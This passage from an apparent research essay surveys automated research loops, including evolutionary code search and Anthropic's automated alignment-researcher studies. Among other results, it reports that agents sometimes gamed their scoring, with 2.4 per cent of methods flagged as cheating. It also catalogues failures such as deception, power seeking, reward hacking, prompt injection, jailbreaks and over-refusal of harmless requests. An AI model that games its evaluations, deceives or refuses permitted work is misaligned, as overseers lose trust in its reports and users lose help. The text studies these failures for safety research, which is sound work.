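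This doesn't automatically widen the relative gap. If both organisations make the same 1 per cent saving, the company can still buy a thousand times as much training as the laboratory. The ratio grows only if the company finds savings that the laboratory can't find or use. Google's scheduling function is an example, because AlphaEvolve tailored it to Google's own jobs and machines. Novikov and colleagues published the code, but it may be of little use in a data centre with a different mix of work.

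Smaller organisations may also save a larger percentage, because they have usually put less effort into optimising their code. AlphaEvolve has been generally available through Google Cloud since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google DeepMind reports that one user, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Doubling the speed of a $1 million training run could save about $500,000. A 1 per cent saving on $1 billion is $10 million, which is 20 times as much, compared with 1,000 times if both saved the same percentage.

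### Can others run the same search cheaply?

Evolutionary search now costs very little when tests are quick. Sakana AI designed its open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, to need fewer attempts than AlphaEvolve. It favours parent programs with high scores but few children so far, rejects edits that are nearly identical to existing code, and sends more requests to the models whose edits have helped most. Lange and colleagues reported that it beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 evaluations. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) report in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that the run cost about $12.

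*optimize_anything* (2026) introduced a rival to OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and compared the two systems using the same model, GPT-5.1. The new system reached the best known score in 63 evaluations, while OpenEvolve fell short after 200. But OpenEvolve reached that score on its 111th attempt when *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) tested it with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.

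| System | Model | Attempts | Model fees | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | not given | not given | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | several | 150 | about $12 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.1 | 200 | $6.85 | 2.6307 |
| optimize_anything | GPT-5.1 | 63 | $3.18 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | Claude Sonnet 5 | 111 | not given | 2.63598 |

The improvement over AlphaEvolve is only about 0.005 per cent. Every system in the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 reached the best known score at least once, one of them on its eighth attempt, so the problem is now too easy to show which system is best.

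Human advice also makes some of these searches look more efficient than they are. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known score, hints about where to put large and small circles, and the name of a suitable optimisation tool. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. It reached its best score in all three runs with the standard prompt but in only one with the minimal prompt.

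They also tested whether evolution was necessary. In the simplest alternative, they asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best one. In another, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score. They spent $20 per method on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The second alternative matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of them and AlphaEvolve on four. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks.

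But a small budget isn't always enough. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while neither alternative found more than 438 and ShinkaEvolve found only 402. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to compute.

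How much computing power a search needs also depends on how much each test takes. Checking whether circles overlap takes almost none, but testing a change to how a language model learns means training a model. Lange and colleagues ran a search of this second kind on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many smaller networks, or "experts". Training such a model requires a penalty that stops it from overusing some experts and neglecting others. To score each proposed penalty, they trained a model with 556 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on more than 2 billion tokens. This took so much computing power that they stopped after 30 attempts.

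Even so, ShinkaEvolve found an addition to the standard penalty that gives extra help to experts that receive very few tokens. Lange and colleagues tested it on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, where it consistently outperformed a penalty used to train popular open models. An open system therefore made a small contribution to capabilities research without a giant company's budget.

A larger budget would have paid for more attempts and larger test models. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. At $2 an hour, testing alone would cost $200,000 for a search through 1,000 candidates. So open systems mostly remove the advantage of owning the search software, but owning the hardware still helps when tests are expensive.

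### How much of the output is new?

A higher score can come from a new idea or from better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by examining 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The researchers recorded every program in each run and used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. The most common type only adjusted numbers in the code. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to improve its score.

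In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted, usually about five attempts earlier. Most attempts did not contribute to the best program. In the mathematical runs, that program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, though each run made 100 attempts.

To test how much tuning alone could achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of these searches and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard optimisation method. After 24 evaluations, 13 of the 15 tuned programs matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run. A much simpler program could therefore have done most of the work in the later part of those searches.

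These results come from runs of 100 attempts, so they may not apply to a search as long as AlphaEvolve's. They suggest that such searches produce far fewer ideas than candidates. This may not matter to a company that wants cheaper training, since a faster kernel saves the same amount whether it contains a new idea or just better-tuned numbers. It matters more in a field limited by a lack of ideas, because tuning an existing method won't provide the missing idea.

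### The need for an automatic evaluator

All of these searches are for outcome-gradable problems, where a program can score success automatically. Novikov and colleagues call this restriction AlphaEvolve's main limitation, and Lange and colleagues report it for ShinkaEvolve too. Many problems in capabilities research qualify, because a program can measure how fast a kernel runs or how well a model predicts text. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but its developers had not optimised it for this.

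Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers who used AlphaEvolve for safety work also reported a large overhead in building and refining the test environment.

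How a person states the problem can matter more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of AlphaEvolve's problems, an inequality for which lower scores are better, so that programs could explore a wider range of solutions. AlphaEvolve had reduced the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. On the new version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple alternatives reached 0.3482 for $20 each, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

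Even a working evaluator may reward the wrong thing. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs that had improved on the public tests of programming contests, this time using the private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Google guarded against this by testing its scheduling function and kernel on data the search had not used.

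The system in *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) is a partial exception, because it runs no code during the search and chooses which programs to develop by how confident the language models are in them. On the circle problem, it came close to the best evolutionary systems. But it still needed an evaluator at the end, because the reported result is the highest score among 128 candidates.

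## Can automated loops do alignment research too?

Some alignment problems also come with a numerical score, so agents can search for solutions in much the same way. Anthropic has published two studies of agents doing this, and calls them automated alignment researchers, or AARs. In the April 2026 study, nine agents worked only on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The August 2026 study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and excessive agreement with the user.

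Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the easiest alignment research to automate would be the kind that experiments or formal methods can check. On this view, doing a lot of this work could then help people automate the rest safely.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The problem in the April study comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Training assistants on people's judgements works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to judge whether it is safe to run. Nobody has such a model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues had a small model stand in for the human and a large one for the superhuman system.

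Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak teacher, which then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling for the student.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

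PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student gets 70 per cent. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would score 0, one that reached the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its teacher would score below 0.

A student model can beat its teacher because it has already learned much of what the task requires. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some internal representation of whether code works. The teacher's labels only need to show which distinction matters for the task. But if training goes on too long, the student can start to learn the teacher's mistakes.

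In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. An extra term in the training objective, which encouraged confident predictions, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The results were much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and developers rely on such predictions to train assistants.

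EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with a different pair of models. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The group also tried other training objectives, relabelled the data and removed suspicious examples, but none of these changes helped consistently.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

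Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with tools for training models and the code for several existing methods. It could post findings to a shared forum, read the other agents' posts and download their code. To test a method, it sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned the method's PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, and let it decide the rest.

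Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. In the example above, those scores would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent of questions right, with a ceiling of 80. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or about $22 per agent-hour.

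The comparison favours the agents in some ways. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a combined 112 hours or so, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adapting published methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could submit predictions for the same test questions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Part of the 0.97 may therefore come from picking methods that happened to suit those questions.

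The unequal hours matter less if the question is what a company can do with compute. Wen and colleagues say their system "turns compute into alignment progress", and a company can add agents much faster than it can hire researchers.

### Why let the agents read their own logs?

When a method fails, an agent must either fix it or abandon it. Evolutionary code search usually bases this choice on the score. Wen and colleagues prefer to have a language model read the experiment's records and choose.

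A new training method might get a negative PGR because the idea is bad, or because the learning rate was so high that the updates to the model grew out of control. A search based only on scores can't distinguish these causes, so it may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log can see that the updates exploded, lower the learning rate and run the method again. Wen and colleagues add that such an agent will improve as language models get better at planning and analysing experiments, whereas fixed rules for selecting programs will not.

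They also found that the agents did better without a fixed workflow. A pipeline that always goes from idea to plan to code to full training, much like The AI Scientist's, made the agents run compute-heavy experiments before they had checked the assumptions behind an idea. Without prescribed steps, they ran small tests first and moved to full training only if the idea still looked sound. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

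These lessons come from trial runs during development, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished questions could also read their logs, but they still abandoned promising ideas too early. The weak-to-strong agents had the advantage of seeing a PGR after every attempt, so they could tell whether a repair had worked.

### What did the agents discover?

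One of the simpler methods, which reached a PGR of 0.68, changes the order in which the student trains on the teacher's labels. The teacher predicts which of two replies people preferred, and may give its choice a 95 per cent probability for one pair but only 52 per cent for another. The method first trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples with the most confident labels, then for three passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. The student learns the main pattern from the labels that are most likely to be right, and the smaller updates later make it harder for doubtful labels to overwrite that pattern.

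One of the existing methods the researchers had tuned trains the student only on confident labels. The agent's version adds the other examples back so the student can learn from them too.

Wen and colleagues describe some of the discoveries as "alien", including a method with a PGR of 0.75. The method checks whether training examples that the student represents similarly inside the model have the same label. It combines this check with two other measures to score each example, and the student trains only on the top half. EleutherAI had tried something similar, removing the 10 per cent of examples whose labels fitted the student's internal representations worst, and got poorer results than with ordinary training. The agents may therefore have made a known idea work, though the models and data also differed.

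### Do the methods work on other problems?

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods and applied them to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the best result from the methods people had tuned. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It depended heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

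A harder test was to use a method in training Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own predictions of which reply is better. On Anthropic's production data, those predictions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited them poorly, because they made the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning.

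The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production, which is fair for the one method Anthropic tried there. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The highest-scoring method may do better or fail in the same way.

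Across these tests, a method worked when the new models and data shared the features it relied on. Anthropic therefore suggested letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search, which is close to what the August study did.

### Ten failures with public tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten problems for which public benchmarks already exist. The blog post in which Chen and colleagues describe the same study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each problem, they kept back one test that the agents never saw:

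| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the unseen test used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Questions with false premises and repeated pressure |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of how the user disguises it | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
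| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checks of summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
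| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set points against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started with a survey of earlier research compiled by four other agents. An agent then chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate model checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned benchmark data and text from stronger models. The agent could then train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

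An evaluator tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of n numbers multiplied together. If a method closed 90, 40 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, its score would be the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 33 per cent. With no improvement on the third benchmark, its score would be zero, though the ordinary average would still be 43 per cent, so agents had to improve on every benchmark.

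### How much safer did the models become?

The agents made progress on all ten failures, but how much varied widely. Their best method closed 82 per cent of the distance to a perfect score for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved on the original model in the unseen test. The improvements remained when Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

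A further check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model rates the worst response from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved on the original models' ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The model that had improved so much on the deception benchmarks still deceived fairly often in new situations.

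The best method for reducing deception addresses inconsistencies such as a small model correctly naming Canberra as the capital of Australia when simply asked, but going along with a document that names Sydney. The agent collected the model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

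The agents' best methods also beat single-attempt proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures those researchers had chosen. In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents sometimes gamed the scoring, and in the August study a monitoring system flagged 2.4 per cent of the methods as cheating.

The safer models were often worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten selected methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The evaluator was supposed to reject methods that damaged general abilities, but its test samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, so it could miss losses that users might notice.

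### What limited the search?

Methods developed on a single benchmark transferred poorly to others. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the distance on that benchmark. It closed only 2 per cent on a second benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the distance by 12 per cent. Three larger teams, each with a single jailbreak benchmark, proposed 1,188 methods in all, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams had not optimised for.

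More attempts also could not make up for a missing technique, so compute was useful mainly when the agents were allowed to use the right ones. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could do. In one run, the agents could build almost any training data but had to use ordinary training on example answers. The agents in that run proposed more methods than in any other, but closed only 4.5 per cent of the distance. In another run, they could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gave, and they closed 18.7 per cent. With a free choice of techniques, they closed 26.4 per cent. Each condition had only one run, but the differences are large.

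The main experiments were fairly cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so 50 agents working for the full 48 hours would have cost $9,600. Training each of the 1,601 proposed methods for half an hour would add about 800 processor-hours, or $3,200 at $4 each, plus the cost of evaluation.

Chen and colleagues also ran a much more expensive version on two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, 12 agents worked for a week with eight high-end graphics processors each, for a total of about 16,000 processor-hours. At $4 an hour, the processors alone would cost about $65,000 per model. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, and the average audit rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. Some other attempts scored better but also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the evaluator rejected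 them. The best permitted result for the larger model came 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions did not improve on it.

### Can a weaker model align a stronger one?

Chen and colleagues came closest to aligning a frontier model in an experiment with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 did the research. It is a slightly less capable model by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse.

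It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, the early version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. Chen and colleagues compare this with Tülu 3, a published training process for open models that used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

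This is stronger evidence for practical use than the Sonnet 4 trial, in which Anthropic transferred a method from small models to a large one. Sonnet 5 worked directly on the model it was meant to improve. But it optimised the audit score directly, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable. The small number of examples is also less surprising because the model had already had some alignment training.

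Working directly on a large model costs more per attempt, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect that tests for such failures will be long and expensive, so progress on alignment may slow compared with capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Who buys alignment research with compute?

These results support the claim that compute can produce research ideas, and extend it to alignment problems with a usable score. The ideas were often adaptations of known techniques, but many worked on tests the agents had not seen. Leike and Anthropic both think volume might make up for a lack of research taste, though Anthropic also says its agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to designing evaluations that agents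 can optimise without overfitting.

Anthropic is both a compute-rich lab and the buyer in these studies. The researchers published their code and ran most of the experiments on small open models, so a university group with a modest budget could repeat many of them. But the Opus 4.8 experiment required an unreleased version of a frontier model, so such a group could not repeat it.

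## Do the loops still need human ideas?

In both of its studies, Anthropic also tested whether agents do better when people tell them where to start. They did in the April study but not in the August one. Human-steered generation depends on a person supplying the direction, and that contribution is worth less if agents find good directions on their own.

### Vague directions helped in April

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem. In one team, each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction. The other team started without separate directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR.

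The undirected agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. To measure the crowding, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at a given moment. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six of them switch to self-training and the other three each work on a different family, H falls to about 1.4 bits. If all nine work on the same family, H is zero. The entropy fell quickly in the undirected team but held up in the directed one.

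In the trial runs, more detailed guidance made the agents perform worse, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas. But Claude wrote that list, so the result doesn't show how well specific ideas from people would have worked. Many of the ideas on the list again involved self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate between models reduced this imbalance but didn't eliminate it.

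The researchers were not especially good at predicting which directions would work, since the agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues call it debatable whether agents need research taste or just diversity. If diversity is enough, the main human contribution in April was to send the agents in different directions, which takes much less skill than having a good idea.

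The comparison involved only one team of each kind. Agents in a team read each other's findings, so nine agents are not nine independent tests, and some of the difference could be luck.

### Specific human ideas made no difference in August

For the August study, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten alignment failures. They compared 30 guided runs, which each started from one of these ideas, with 30 unguided runs, in which the agents chose their own direction. In a guided run, the agents first had to implement the human idea faithfully and measure how well it worked. They could then improve it, combine it with other methods or abandon it for something clearly better. The guided and unguided runs reached similar scores.

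All the agents in a guided run started from the same idea, so this comparison couldn't show whether a variety of human ideas would help. Chen and colleagues tested that separately on jailbreaks. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each of their five agents. The teams without a human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

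The five different ideas made the search more varied at first. Across eight families of methods, the teams with different ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the teams that shared an idea. This lead disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the search all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally popular families, so the teams with different ideas went from the equivalent of nearly four families to little more than one.

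### Why might the results differ?

Nobody has run an experiment to explain the disagreement, so any account of it is interpretation. One possible reason is that the August agents already had plenty of human ideas, since the literature survey they began with included instructions for reproducing each method. A new proposal may add little to that. Chen and colleagues point out that guided and unguided agents read the same survey. Their comparison therefore tests who should choose the starting direction, not whether agents could do without any human ideas.

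A small experiment on sycophancy suggests that the loops couldn't so easily do without human ideas. Among agents without internet access, those that had the survey closed 29.4 per cent of the distance to a perfect score, while those without it closed 20.7 per cent. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this 8.7-point gap.

How specific a direction is may also matter. A vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, leaves room for many methods, so an agent can stay with it after the first few fail. A specific idea takes only a few attempts to test. After testing theirs, the August agents could turn to whatever was leading the shared leaderboard, which may be why they lost their variety so quickly. Giving the August agents vague directions like those in April would test this explanation.

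The agents also ran on different models, Claude Opus 4.6 in April and Opus 4.8 in August. The newer model may be better at choosing where to start. It was no better at keeping its approaches varied, so any improvement would have to come from choosing a good one to converge on.

How much a team loses by converging on one approach depends on the problem. The ten failures in the August study have established remedies, so a team loses little by settling on one that works. The weak-to-strong problem was more open. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' discoveries, which had PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93 and worked on different principles. A team that settled early on self-training could have missed most of them.

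The August result comes from many more runs, so it is the stronger evidence, at least for well-studied problems. Human direction may still help on problems where nobody yet knows which family of methods is best.

### Agents against 28 researchers

The 30 human ideas also served as a baseline. The researchers who proposed them had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented it and trained the target model with it three times.

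The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours of search on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. A team of five agents would therefore spend about $128 on fees in 6.4 hours, plus the cost of graphics processors. One human idea could cost up to $1,200.

This average partly reflects how low some of the human scores were. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. The scoring also put untested proposals at a disadvantage, because an agent could see which benchmark had reduced its score to zero and try again, but the researchers could not revise their ideas.

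The agents also had far more attempts. Their result for each failure is the best of about 150 methods, while there were about four human ideas per failure. If the scores of human and machine ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four. Some of that lead would be luck, because the scores are noisy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' figure upwards. The rest would be a real benefit of trying more ideas.

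For these reasons, they don't treat the result as a direct contest. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. They add that researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas.

For reducing deception, the best human proposal had the same core idea as the agents' method, which was to train the model to answer consistently under pressure. The main difference was that the researcher wanted to concentrate the training on prompts where the model had given in, instead of using the agents' pairs of true and false statements. A person could clearly have had the central idea, so the agents' advantage here probably lay in testing and refining it.

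### Do the agents keep having the same idea?

Agents working on the same failure usually settled on one type of training. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents began by training on example answers and switched to preference optimisation when it scored better.

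Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how much their scores improved. But the agents rarely tried anything far from the published literature, so we can't tell from the data how well a very different approach would have done.

To find out, the researchers repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking with a novelty filter. Before an agent could train a model with a new method, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web for similar work and rated how surprising the method was on a scale from 1 to 100. Only methods that scored above 60 could go ahead. Most solid but incremental research falls between 41 and 60. An agent could revise and resubmit a rejected proposal any number of times.

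The filter raised the novelty score of the best sycophancy method from 39 to 64 and of the best power-seeking method from 42 to 66. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively, so the agents' methods were about as novel even without the filter. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the unfiltered search on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking.

The results were different on the Petri audit, where the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was less safe than the ordinary one and barely safer than no training. Each failure had only one filtered search, so it is hard to conclude more than that novelty sometimes helps. The novelty scores are also uncertain because they come from language models, including the one that ran the filter.

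Loops for capabilities research narrow in a similar way. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically tests models' ideas for training language models. Evolutionary search based on the test results found ideas that clearly beat the standard solutions. When the researchers used the same results for reinforcement learning, the model converged on simple ideas, and its average score rose but its best ideas did not improve.

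*PACEvolve* (2026) lists this kind of narrowing among three core failures of evolutionary search agents. It happens when an agent keeps refining one solution and stops looking elsewhere. To counter this, the system makes a stalled search backtrack, so software may be able to supply some of the variety that people supplied in April.

### Human and machine ideas in blind tests

All these loops score ideas by testing them. Other researchers have asked experts to judge ideas directly, starting with Si, Yang and Hashimoto in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). In their study, 49 researchers each wrote one idea about prompting language models, on topics that included safety and bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The machine ideas scored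 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8.

The contest was uneven, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, because the machine ideas were selected from a large pool and each person contributed only one. The model wrote 4,000 short drafts per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, and new batches contained more and more repeats. The writers came up with 37 of the 49 human ideas on the spot for the study, and on average they ranked their submissions at about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas.

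Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the results, again without knowing the source:

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Machine ideas before | Machine ideas after |
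|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is less certain that the machine ideas ended up worse, because the final differences were not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The scores before and after were only weakly related, so even experts could not reliably tell from a proposal whether it would work.

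The people carrying out the ideas could change experimental details but not the method, whereas a loop can drop a failing idea after an hour and try another, so it can tolerate many ideas that only sound good. Where tests are slow or unavailable, someone has to judge the proposals by reading them, and this study suggests that readers would have overrated the machine ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, though, and the gap may be smaller for newer models.

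Two studies from 2026 compare the kinds of ideas that people and newer models produce. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each one, they identified four to eight earlier papers that it probably built on, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those papers and asked them to propose a new idea.

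Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas started from a need to link separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. Replacing one part of an existing method was the central step in 9.1 per cent of human ideas but only 0.9 per cent of the ideas from two models that the researchers examined more closely. When given the same earlier papers, the two models' ideas were more similar to each other than to the human idea, so a loop that mixes models may gain less variety than its designers hope.

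Extra reasoning made the models' ideas even less varied. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan let two models reason before answering, the share of linking ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent for one model and from 52 to 59 per cent for the other. The study shows that the models' ideas differ from the human ones and are less varied, but not that they are worse, because nobody carried out any of the ideas and the human ones had already passed peer review.

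*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares machine ideas with the choices researchers made in real papers. The machine ideas fully matched 24 per cent of the checklist items about the research problem. The rate was only 5 per cent each for the gap in earlier work, the motivation and the method. Systems can therefore arrive at roughly the same problem as a human researcher but approach it differently.

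### What does this mean for steering a base model?

Kees and Janus valued base models for their varied output. Anthropic's studies support part of their argument, since the agents in them run on models trained as assistants and converge on similar ideas unless something prevents it. A researcher using Loom with a base model might find directions that such agents would never choose. In April, the agents needed a set of different, fairly vague directions.

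The August results make this less promising. Five different human ideas gave the jailbreak teams some variety, but it soon disappeared and didn't improve the final score. Directions from a base model might disappear just as quickly unless the agents had to stick to them. The novelty filter also got more unusual methods out of an assistant model without anyone steering it.

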